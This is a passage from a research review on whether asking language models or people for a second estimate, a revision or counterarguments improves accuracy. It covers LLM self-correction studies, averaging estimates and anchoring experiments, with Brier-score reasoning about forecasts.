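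The study also includes a control that many others lack, a fresh answer to each question. Over ten runs of each kind, four of the five models did about equally well on the mathematics task whether or not they could see their first answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.9% with it and 82.9% without it. On film ratings, all five models did worse when they could see their first answer. The researchers write that no model gained significantly from reflection on any task, but their results show one significant gain, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rose from 53.0% to 54.8% on the order-of-events task. One small gain among 15 comparisons does little to change the overall result. On the mathematics and order-of-events tasks, the changes made in the second pass looked mostly random.

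The models had some ability to detect their mistakes. On the mathematics task, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, but they often replaced one wrong answer with another. To test correction separately from detection, the researchers told the models whether each first answer was right. Choosing at random from the three remaining options would correct a wrong answer 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o did about as well as guessing and the other two models corrected about 17%. Much of the benefit of this feedback came from preventing the models from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

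Poor first answers don't explain the failure either, because people mostly improved the answers that models had written, whereas models generally made one another's film ratings worse. Part of the damage came from the prompt, which asked the reviser to agree or disagree with the earlier answer and so may have encouraged changes. With a neutral prompt that asked for a revision only if the model identified a specific error, the models revised much less and the ratings still got worse, but by less.

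On the mathematics task, accuracy also fell for newer models, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Repeating the process didn't help either. In tests of up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, almost all of any gain came from the first revision, and a model improved only when it saw an answer from a stronger model.

### Tasks on which revision helps

Still, models sometimes improve their answers unaided. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on up to three tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, school mathematics, and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on the yes-or-no questions, where 20 of 28 models did worse, compared with 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 on the causal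 questions.

The net result often hides many changes in both directions, as these four cases show:

| Model and task | Correct at first | Repaired | Overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 230 of 1,319 | 381 | 44 | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 1,049 of 1,319 | 130 | 44 | +6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal questions | 1,496 of 2,246 | 301 | 50 | +11.2 points |
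| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 2,921 of 3,270 | 122 | 159 | −1.1 points |

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most accuracy of the four models, even though it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones, because it had so few correct answers to begin with. Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share of its wrong answers as Llama-3.1-8B, 35%, but lost accuracy even though it changed only about 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

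The largest gains need some caution. A first-pass accuracy of 17% on school mathematics is suspiciously low, so part of that gain may come from formatting, the problem Chen, Qu and Wang found in *The Calibration Floor*. Zhang could check the matching records of first and second answers for only two combinations, neither of which included Llama-3.1-8B. The study also doesn't compare revisions with fresh answers. Some losses were also large, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B falling from 81.7% to 40.4% on the causal questions.

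Zhang compared five instructions on the yes-or-no questions and found that those pushing models harder to switch overturned more correct answers than they repaired wrong ones. Zhang also trained small selector programs to decide whether a second pass was worthwhile, based on the first answer and signs of the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For another model, the selector missed a gain of almost 28 points that revising every answer would have brought. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show that every selector was tested on questions not used to tune it.

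Stav and colleagues offer an explanation of why tasks differ so much. They tested five models, from Mistral Large to Gemini 3 Pro, and chose tasks on which they thought a second look might help. The clearest is Boolean satisfiability, where the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Accuracy rose for every model:

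| Model | First answer | After revision | Share of all answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |

On the second pass, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers without making any correct ones wrong. This is hard to explain as random change, so the second pass must have distinguished wrong answers from correct ones. Solving every problem again from scratch would probably have lost some of the correct answers.

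The evidence is weaker where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% after revising its answers, even though it changed well over half of its correct answers to wrong ones (8.5 of the 13.5 points). When most first answers are wrong, switching to any other option can raise the score. With five options per question, always switching at random would give about 22%. Stav and colleagues did not compare revisions with fresh answers or random switching, so the gain may not reflect better judgment.

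The same pattern appears within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Two other language models rated each task for how easy its answers are to verify. The average gain from revision was larger on the more verifiable tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly. It was also larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, the gain was negligible or negative.

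Revision also slightly lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score in the word game Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another guess several target words. Many clues are acceptable, so a model has no clear test of whether to keep its first one. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns. The other four models scored better after revision.

### Errors that a model misses in its own text

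Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest kind of case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the error is "The answer is 3." The model corrects this error when it is in the user's message, but may end its reply without correcting it when the error is its own.

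Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the correct answer when an error is in its own text rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the correct answer in 60% of cases when the error is the user's and 21% when it is in the model's own text has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning, tested on simple questions, school mathematics and harder problems. These models could correct the same errors in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

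Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Most examples in ordinary training sets for chat models contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", whereas sets written by reasoning models contain many. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Even without further training, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

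These percentages describe errors that Tsui planted, so they don't measure the share of mistakes that models miss in everyday use. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. Every text in the experiment contained an error, so the results also don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

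Models didn't improve when Tao and colleagues tried roughly what this finding suggests, which is showing a model its own forecast as if someone else had written it. Moving an answer into the user's message seems to help when the answer contains a visible error that the model knows how to fix. It is less likely to help when the first answer was already the best the model could do.

### "Could you be wrong?"

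In *Could you be wrong*, the psychologist Thomas Hills (2025) recommends asking a model the title question after it replies. The question is more pointed than "check your answer" because it mentions error, but less specific than a prompt that names an alternative, because it doesn't say in which direction the answer might be off. A forecast of 80%, for example, could be too high or too low.

Hills gives three demonstrations with ChatGPT-4o. In the first, the model had to assign either "Sara" or "John" to each word in a list, and it gave Sara the words about home and family and John those about business. When asked if it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In the second, the model picked one of the listed answers to a medical question about a disorder that doesn't exist, and explained its choice by analogy with real medicine. It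 pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional only when asked if it could be wrong. In the third, it described the theory that too much choice makes people less satisfied, but mentioned failed replications and critical reviews only after being asked the same question.

Hills ran each case more than ten times and reports similar replies every time and comparable results from three other models. The demonstrations show that a model can leave relevant knowledge out of its first reply, and that a short question can get the model to include it. That could matter when a first forecast overlooked something important.

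Hills's examples don't measure whether answers become more accurate. He chose cases in which he already knew what was wrong with the first reply, and he didn't score the answers before or after asking the question. He also didn't ask it about a set of correct answers, so we can't tell how often it raises doubts about them. In the printed excerpts, the model always begins with "Yes, I could be wrong" or nearly the same words, which is true of almost any answer and doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad ones. In the example with the names, the model offered to write a new list but didn't write one. Under the definitions used here, that reply is a restatement, however perceptive its account of the stereotypes.

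### What a forecast leaves to check

Nearly all these experiments used tasks whose answers someone can check immediately, and the clearest improvement came on the one where the model could check its own answer. A probability offers much less to check. A model that forecasts an 80% chance that UK growth will exceed 0.6% can verify that it has read the question correctly (growth of exactly 0.6% would count as a no), that its arithmetic is right, and that its probabilities for different ranges of growth add up to 100%. With a generic request to check, the model might well catch mistakes like these. But once it has corrected them, nothing in the question shows whether the forecast should be 80% or 70%.

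The film ratings task is the closest to forecasting in these studies, since its answers are also numbers scored by squared error. All five models got worse at it. Tao and colleagues suggest that the second answers may have drifted toward each model's default ratings, though they don't rule out other explanations. A similar drift in forecasting would be a form of rescaling, even if it improved the Brier score.

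Film ratings are still an imperfect substitute for forecasts. The model had the review to read, and the reviewer had already chosen a rating, while a forecaster has to estimate something that hasn't happened yet. The self-critique prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested produced real forecasts, and its score comes later in this report, but it is a single-pass instruction.

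## Asking for a second estimate and averaging the two

In the experiments so far, the second answer usually replaced the first. A forecaster can also keep both and average them, which can improve accuracy even when the second answer is no better than the first. Psychologists call this benefit the wisdom of the inner crowd, after the finding that the average of many people's estimates is more accurate than most of the individual estimates.

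### Why an average can beat both answers

Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two estimates, and let d be the difference between the estimates, which equals e₁ − e₂. The average has an error of (e₁ + e₂)/2. Expanding the squares shows that

((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − (d/2)²

The squared error of the average is the mean of the two squared errors minus (d/2)², where d is the difference between the two forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the event about UK growth 80%, then 60%, and it does not happen. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.50. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.49, which is lower by 0.01, or (0.2/2)². If the event had happened, the mean would have been 0.10 and the average forecast would have had a squared error of 0.09, again lower by 0.01.

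This gain is relative to picking one of the two answers at random. On a single question, the average can't beat both forecasts, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and both forecasts lie on the same side of it. Over many questions it can. Let B₁ and B₂ be the Brier scores of the first and second answers, and let D be the mean of d² across the questions. The average then scores

(B₁ + B₂)/2 − D/4

which is better than both B₁ and B₂ whenever they differ by less than D/2. If the two answers always differ by 20 points, D is 0.04, so the second answers can be up to 0.02 worse than the first and the average will still beat the first.

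### A second guess without further advice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this on people in 2008, using eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group answered all eight and then, without warning, had to make a second, different guess at each. Another group made its second guesses three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students in Belgium, having registered their methods in advance. The table shows mean squared errors, in squared percentage points:

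| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks (173 people) | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate (471 people) | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks (140 people) | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, the second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. In the immediate groups, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by about 8%. The standardized effect in these groups (the mean improvement divided by its standard deviation across people) was modest, at 0.28 in the original and 0.40 in the replication.

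It is less clear whether waiting helps. In the original data, the gain over the first guess was about twice as large after three weeks, but in the replication it was 50 after the delay and 48 without it. The delay in the replication widened the typical gap between the two guesses from about 16 points to 19, which by the identity should have increased the gain, but it also made the second guesses less accurate relative to the first, and the two effects nearly canceled. The groups also worked in different settings, the immediate group under supervision in a laboratory and the delayed group online.

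### Assuming that the first estimate is wrong

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) introduced the instruction to assume that a first estimate is off the mark, as part of a method called dialectical bootstrapping. The second estimate doesn't have to be better than the first, but it is meant to draw on different knowledge so that its error differs and averaging can partly cancel the two errors.

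The researchers asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th centuries. Fifty then saw their first dates again and followed the dialectical instructions. The other 51 estimated again without seeing their first dates or getting special instructions. For comparison, the researchers also averaged each person's first estimate with one from another participant chosen at random.

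| Second estimate | Reduction in error from averaging | Estimates on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, no special instructions | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person, dialectical instructions | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The dialectical estimates were not reliably more accurate than the first ones, so most of the benefit depended on averaging the two. Averaging helped 36 of the 50 people and hurt 12.

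The two groups had different incentives. The dialectical group's chance of a prize depended on the better of its two estimates, which rewards bold second guesses. Herzog and Hertwig tested the effect of this incentive by giving it to 50 more people without the instructions, and their gain was only 0.7%. But no group saw its first answers and then estimated again without the instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of seeing the first answer.

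A 2013 reanalysis by White and Antonakis, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, raised a more serious problem. People without the instructions repeated their first date 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the dialectical group. The original measure was each person's median improvement across the 40 questions, which is sensitive to repeated answers. If averaging improves 18 of someone's answers, worsens 14 and leaves 8 unchanged because the person repeated the date, the median improvement is zero. If instructions force the person to change those 8 answers as well, and 4 get better and 4 get worse, the median becomes positive even though the extra changes helped only as often as they hurt.

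White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from about 131 to 126, with nearly identical standardized effects of 0.38 and 0.39. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They accepted that the advantage of the instructions depends on the measure, but defended their own measure, arguing that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact and that the instructions are partly meant to overcome it.

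The choice of measure is easier for forecasts because the Brier score is a mean. A forecast repeated unchanged adds zero to the change in score, and changes that don't improve accuracy can't produce a gain by shifting a median. Neither side used a mean in its analysis, since a few wildly wrong dates would have dominated it, so the experiment doesn't establish that dialectical instructions would improve a Brier score more than a plain second estimate does. Herzog and Hertwig do mention similar gains in forecasts of the 2007 Swiss election, which people made once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them.

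Telling people to contradict themselves may have another use. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) found that people told to do so were more likely to combine their two estimates instead of trying to pick the better one.

### Asking which way the first guess was wrong

One step of the dialectical instructions is to judge whether the first estimate was too high or too low. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, tested this step on its own in nine studies with 8,465 people. Everyone saw their first guess and had to make a different one. Before making the second guess, a randomly chosen group also had to say whether the true value was above or below the first.

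Gaertig and Simmons describe two ways people might produce a second guess. Suppose the true value is 55%, and someone's guesses vary around 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The first guess is 62%, a squared error of 49. If the person thinks about the question afresh, the second guess comes from the same distribution as the first and will probably be lower, so the average has an expected squared error of about 37. If the person instead starts from 62% and moves up or down at random, with the same spread, the expected squared error of the average rises to 74, because the move only adds noise to the first guess. Both second guesses differ from the first, but only the fresh one adds information about where the person's guesses usually fall.

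In most of the studies, people estimated what share of survey participants had a certain preference or habit. In one, they predicted the margins of upcoming basketball games, which the researchers compared with the betting market's predictions. The table shows how often the average of the two guesses was closer than the first guess alone:

| Task | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
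| Survey shares, online | 51.1% | 46.5% |
| Survey shares, laboratory | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| Basketball margins | 54.8% | 50.4% |
| Survey shares between 30% and 70% | 50.9% | 47.9% |
| Survey shares below 20% or above 80% | 53.1% | 57.9% |

Two further studies of survey shares found smaller drops that could have been due to chance. These percentages measure how often averaging gave the more accurate estimate, not how much accuracy changed.

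The last two rows come from a study designed to explain the others. People who had to say whether the true share was above or below their first guess were more likely to move further from the middle of the scale. In the laboratory study, 40% of their second guesses were more extreme than the first, compared with 29% without the question. First guesses in the early studies were too extreme about three quarters of the time, so moving further from the middle usually made them worse. When the true share was very high or very low, first guesses tended to be too moderate, and the same shift helped. Asking instead whether the true share was above or below 50% did not cause this harm.

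The same problem can arise with any prompt that pushes forecasts in one direction. If a prompt for counterarguments or a story of failure lowers an 80% forecast to 60%, the result depends on whether 80% was too high to begin with. The table gives the part of the expected Brier score that the forecaster controls, (f − p)², for different true probabilities:

| True probability | Keep 80% | Replace it with 60% | Average, 70% |
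|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Averaging is never the worst choice in this table, but it is the best only when the true probability is close to 70%. It halves the change made by the second prompt, whether or not that change was right. If a prompt moves every forecast toward 50%, averaging the old and new forecasts is a milder form of rescaling, and it helps only an overconfident forecaster.

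### Several estimates in one reply

Instead of making a second request, a forecaster can ask a language model for several estimates at once. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this in preregistered and exploratory analyses of 31,672 units, each roughly one question under one set of conditions. The standard prompt asked for five estimates and a weight for how likely each one was, and a program calculated the weighted average.

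In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with the most weight on 1% and 2%. The weighted average was 1.925%, so asking for four more estimates changed the answer by less than 0.1 percentage points.

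The main experiment covered six configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 45 preregistered tests, some of which compared the two formats, only one showed an effect reliably larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and that effect was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b had just been told that an outcome had occurred and had to state its probability, asking for five estimates raised its average error by 10.7 points. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by 4.2 points.

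A later preregistered experiment, with 1,280 units and four smaller models, separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. Some questions required combining a base rate with new evidence. Others required combining the rates of two groups, described either by their successes or by their failures, so that Jhang could also measure the gap between the answers to the two descriptions. All the figures are errors in percentage points:

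| Request | Base rate and evidence | Two groups | Gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three errors by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the estimates in those same replies equally, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points, so the increase must have come from changes in the models' estimates rather than the weighting. Several estimates beat a single one on the questions about two groups, but most of that improvement came from one model, Gemma 4.

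A model could calculate the answers to all these questions, which explains why plain arithmetic did so well. It can't calculate the probability that UK growth will exceed 0.6% in the same way, so the results can't show how the format would affect real forecasts. They do show that asking for more numbers doesn't reliably improve an estimate.

Estimates in one reply are not independent, because the model generates each one from text that includes the earlier ones. The format also encourages a tidy spread around a central value, as in the example of Tomasz. Averaging the estimates then mostly returns that central value, even though the spread may look like disagreement.

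A formula shows how much independence matters. Suppose that n estimates share a systematic error b, and that each also has a random error with variance σ². If ρ is the correlation between any two of the random errors, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five estimates removes 80% of the random part if they are independent (ρ = 0), but only 8% if ρ is 0.9. Averaging leaves b² unchanged, whatever the correlation or the number of estimates.

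### Fresh answers from the same model

A developer can easily get independent random errors from a model by asking the same question in several new conversations. The model from earlier answers 60% half the time and 80% the other half. If the event does not happen, a single answer has an expected Brier score of 0.50. Averaging two fresh answers lowers the expected score to 0.495, and averaging a great many brings it close to 0.49. More samples can't lower it further, because the remaining error comes from the model's average answer, 70%.

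Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tried repeated sampling with ten models that are now old. They drew 30 answers to each question and compared the median with the mean, the most common answer and the single answer a model gives with randomness turned off. One set of questions asked how many marbles, sweets or coins would fit in various containers. The other two asked about events after the models' training data ended, such as how many vehicles Ford would sell in the second quarter of 2024 and what share of the vote Kamala Harris would win in each US state. The median was best or tied for best on all three sets. On the two sets about later events, the median of just five answers beat the most common answer among 30.

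The benefit varied widely. On the container questions, Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from 6.55 times the true number with a single answer to 0.49 times with the median, while GPT-4's fell only from 1.04 to 1.00. The mean often did badly because a few absurd answers can ruin it. That is less of a danger with probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the averaging identity applies to the mean.

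Sampling did not remove errors that the answers shared. The medians for the US election still leaned toward the Democrats overall, and sampling helped less consistently in an additional test on the 2025 German election. Reducing a shared error requires a source with different errors, which is probably why another person's estimate helped more in Basel than a second estimate from the same person. A different model might help in the same way, whether its forecast is included in an average or in a discussion among several models.

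A second pass in the same conversation is a poor substitute for a fresh answer if the model repeats the answer it can see, as Kumaran and colleagues' main model did when it received no advice. In that case d is zero, and the average equals the first estimate.

### When to keep both answers

The rule derived at the start of this section implies that replacing the first answers beats averaging only if the second pass improves the Brier score by more than D/2. For revisions of 20 points, the threshold is 0.02, which is larger than almost any effect that Schoenegger and colleagues found for the prompts in their first experiment. For revisions of 10 points, it is 0.005. Replacing the first forecast outright therefore requires much stronger evidence when the revision is large than when it is small.

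A second pass can meet that standard when it finds a definite mistake. A forecaster who first counted growth of exactly 0.6% as a yes, and then notices that the question says "exceed", should drop the old forecast, because an average would keep half the mistake. The new forecast should also replace the old one when it uses important new information, or when a model can check its answer, as with the logical formulas in the previous section.

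A second pass can be so poor that averaging it with the first does harm. The squared error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's film ratings rose from 1.59 to 2.06 on the second pass. Keeping the first ratings was the best choice unless the two sets typically differed by about one point or more on the ten-point scale, in which case averaging them would have reduced the error.

Most forecast revisions probably fall between these cases, with a second answer about as good as the first and no clear reason to prefer either. Averaging the two is then a sensible default. It also means that a prompt asking a model to reconsider has to beat the average of two fresh answers, not just the first answer. Two fresh answers take about as much compute as an answer and a revision, and averaging them already removes half of the random error.

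## Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite is one way to bring different knowledge into a second estimate. The forecaster lists reasons the first answer might be wrong, then answers the question again.

Several prompts resemble considering the opposite but ask for something slightly different. A list of pros and cons covers both sides, so forecasters can put most of their effort into the side they already favor. In the devil's advocate technique, which *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists as a separate remedy for overconfidence, one member of a team argues for the alternative, so the forecaster hears objections without having to come up with them. Considering an alternative is broader than considering the opposite. A forecast of 0.7% economic growth has many alternatives, including 0.3% and 1.2%, but on a yes-or-no question the only alternative is the opposite. Dialectical bootstrapping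 also starts by assuming the first estimate is wrong, but the second estimate is meant to be averaged with it. Asking "Could you be wrong?" gives the forecaster no guidance on where to look for the error.

### A request to be fair

People tend to rate evidence more highly when it supports what they already believe, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two remedies. In the first experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty assessed research on whether it lowers murder rates. The experimenters told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side" (quoted in the LessWrong post *Why won't some people listen to reason*).

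According to Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), asking people to be fair had no effect. Supporters of the death penalty still thought the evidence favored it, and opponents still thought it favored abolition, as in an earlier experiment without the request. People who considered the opposite did not rate the studies they agreed with as better than the others.

The second experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They may look only for evidence that fits. Someone who suspects that a new colleague is outgoing might ask about parties but never about quiet evenings at home. In both experiments, the researchers prompted people to consider the opposite, either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both times, considering the opposite corrected more of the bias than the request to be fair did.

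The request to be fair resembles a generic reflection prompt, since it states a goal but gives no procedure. Lord and colleagues point out that it also put more pressure on people to appear unbiased. If people had only been trying to please the experimenters, it should have worked at least as well as the other instructions.

These experiments measured bias, but nobody checked the accuracy of the participants' conclusions against the true effect of the death penalty. A reader with good independent evidence on the question has some reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a study that contradicts it. Rating both studies alike would remove the bias the experiments measured, but it could make that reader's conclusion less accurate.

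### Writing down reasons against an answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested people's confidence on questions with known answers. People chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that their choice was correct. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten others of similar difficulty for which they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option.

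| Measure | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.221 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence, the gap between the first two rows, fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Rescaling can't account for the whole improvement in the Brier score. Even perfect recalibration of the ordinary answers would only have removed the reliability term, leaving a score of 0.224. The remaining gain of 0.015 came from more correct answers and better resolution, though neither of those changes was statistically significant on its own. (The uncertainty term could change here because the event being forecast was that the person's own answer was correct.)

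This is the best accuracy result in the early research, but it came from a single-pass instruction, because people wrote a thorough list of pros and cons before choosing an answer. The second experiment came closer to a second pass. People chose an answer, then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each before stating a probability. Each person answered 30 questions without writing reasons and 30 with them.

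| Reason requested | People | Correct answers | Average stated probability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Against the answer | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues concluded that only the contradicting reason helped, because the improvement in reliability was statistically significant only in the group that wrote contradicting reasons alone. But the group that wrote one reason of each kind had the same 0.006 improvement in reliability and the same 0.9-point fall in average confidence. The results therefore don't show that a reason against works better alone than alongside a reason for. Overconfidence did fall more in the group that wrote only contradicting reasons, by 2.2 points compared with 1.0, but most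 of that reduction came from a higher share of correct answers. These people had chosen their answers before writing any reasons, so unless they later changed their answers, the reasons could not have made them more accurate.

The researchers still had reason to suspect that a reason for an answer interferes with a reason against it. People who wrote both often produced a contradicting reason that only qualified the supporting one or cast doubt on it. Asking another 44 people to write a reason for each option before choosing didn't improve their calibration either. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, students played expert witnesses hired by one side in a child abuse case. Telling them to consider arguments both for and against the hypothesis did not eliminate their bias toward the side that hired them.

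*Insightful or Wishful* (2010) studied lawyers who predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. Having some of them also think of reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration. Their task was closer to forecasting than either general-knowledge experiment, so the gains from those experiments may not carry over to forecasts.

### Arguing against an anchor

People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just considered, a bias known as anchoring. The first forecast can act as an anchor in any second pass. In earlier research, neither prizes for accuracy nor warnings that told people which way the number would pull them reduced anchoring.

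*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested whether considering counterarguments reduces anchoring in 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told each expert he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks or about 5,000, then asked for the expert's own valuation. Before asking half the experts for their valuation, he also said that a friend thought his figure was too high (or too low) and asked them for arguments against it.

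| Figure mentioned | Average valuation without counterarguments | Average valuation with counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 marks | 3,130 marks |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 marks | 2,783 marks |

Counterarguments narrowed the gap between the two groups by two thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347. Whether they made the valuations more accurate depends on which price is the standard. An independent expert had said that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. With counterarguments, both averages moved closer to 3,300, but the average of the experts who heard the high figure moved further from 4,500.

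In the second study, 31 students forecast the probability that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the probability that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. They first compared each probability with an anchor of 20% or 80%, which they believed a random device had picked. Some then listed three arguments for each event, some listed three against, and some listed none. Listing arguments against the event lowered the estimates by 0.63 standard deviations after the 80% anchor and by 0.28 after the 20% anchor. Listing arguments for it raised them by about 0.5 after either anchor. The anchor's effect did not change significantly, although a study this small could easily have missed a change.

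Arguments move a forecast in the direction they support, wherever it started. "List reasons why this might not happen" is therefore a request to consider the opposite only if the forecast is high. A forecaster who has just said 20% would be listing more support for that answer, and would likely lower the forecast further. A prompt meant for many questions has to refer to the forecaster's own answer rather than the event.

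The researchers did not score these forecasts. Kohl lost in 1998 and his opponents nominated Gerhard Schröder, so lower probabilities would have earned better Brier scores on both questions.

### Why counterarguments might work

Mussweiler and colleagues attribute anchoring to the facts a question brings to mind. When people are asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they first consider whether it might cost about that much, and remember facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when they make an estimate. Koriat and colleagues similarly proposed that people are overconfident because they search mainly for evidence that supports the answer they prefer. On either account, asking for contrary evidence helps because it leads people to consider evidence they left out, while asking for supporting evidence adds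 little because they have already found it.

The benefit doesn't seem to come from people working harder and taking the task more seriously when they write reasons, because writing a supporting reason also takes effort and had no effect on calibration. Politeness can explain at most part of the mechanics' results. A mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and being asked about the drawbacks of the price gives him permission to do so. But counterarguments also raised the valuations after the low figure, and customers don't mind hearing that their cars are worth more. Politeness also fits poorly with the election study, where people thought the anchors were random.

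The number of arguments gives weaker support. Among experts who heard the high figure, those who listed more arguments against it tended to give lower valuations, but the correlation (−0.39) fell short of statistical significance. Among those who heard the low figure, there was no reliable relationship, perhaps because they found that price reasonable and could think of only 1.3 arguments against it on average.

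Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, considered two further rivals. Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely, so someone who explains two opposite outcomes might simply settle halfway between them. Or the person might become confused and choose the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman's own proposal was that explaining a second outcome shows people that the future is less predictable than they thought, which leads them to imagine other outcomes as well. With only two possible outcomes, all three accounts can predict the same answer, so the researchers used questions with more. In one of their examples, a pupil who moves from special education to an ordinary class may improve, stay the same or do worse. The accounts then make different predictions:

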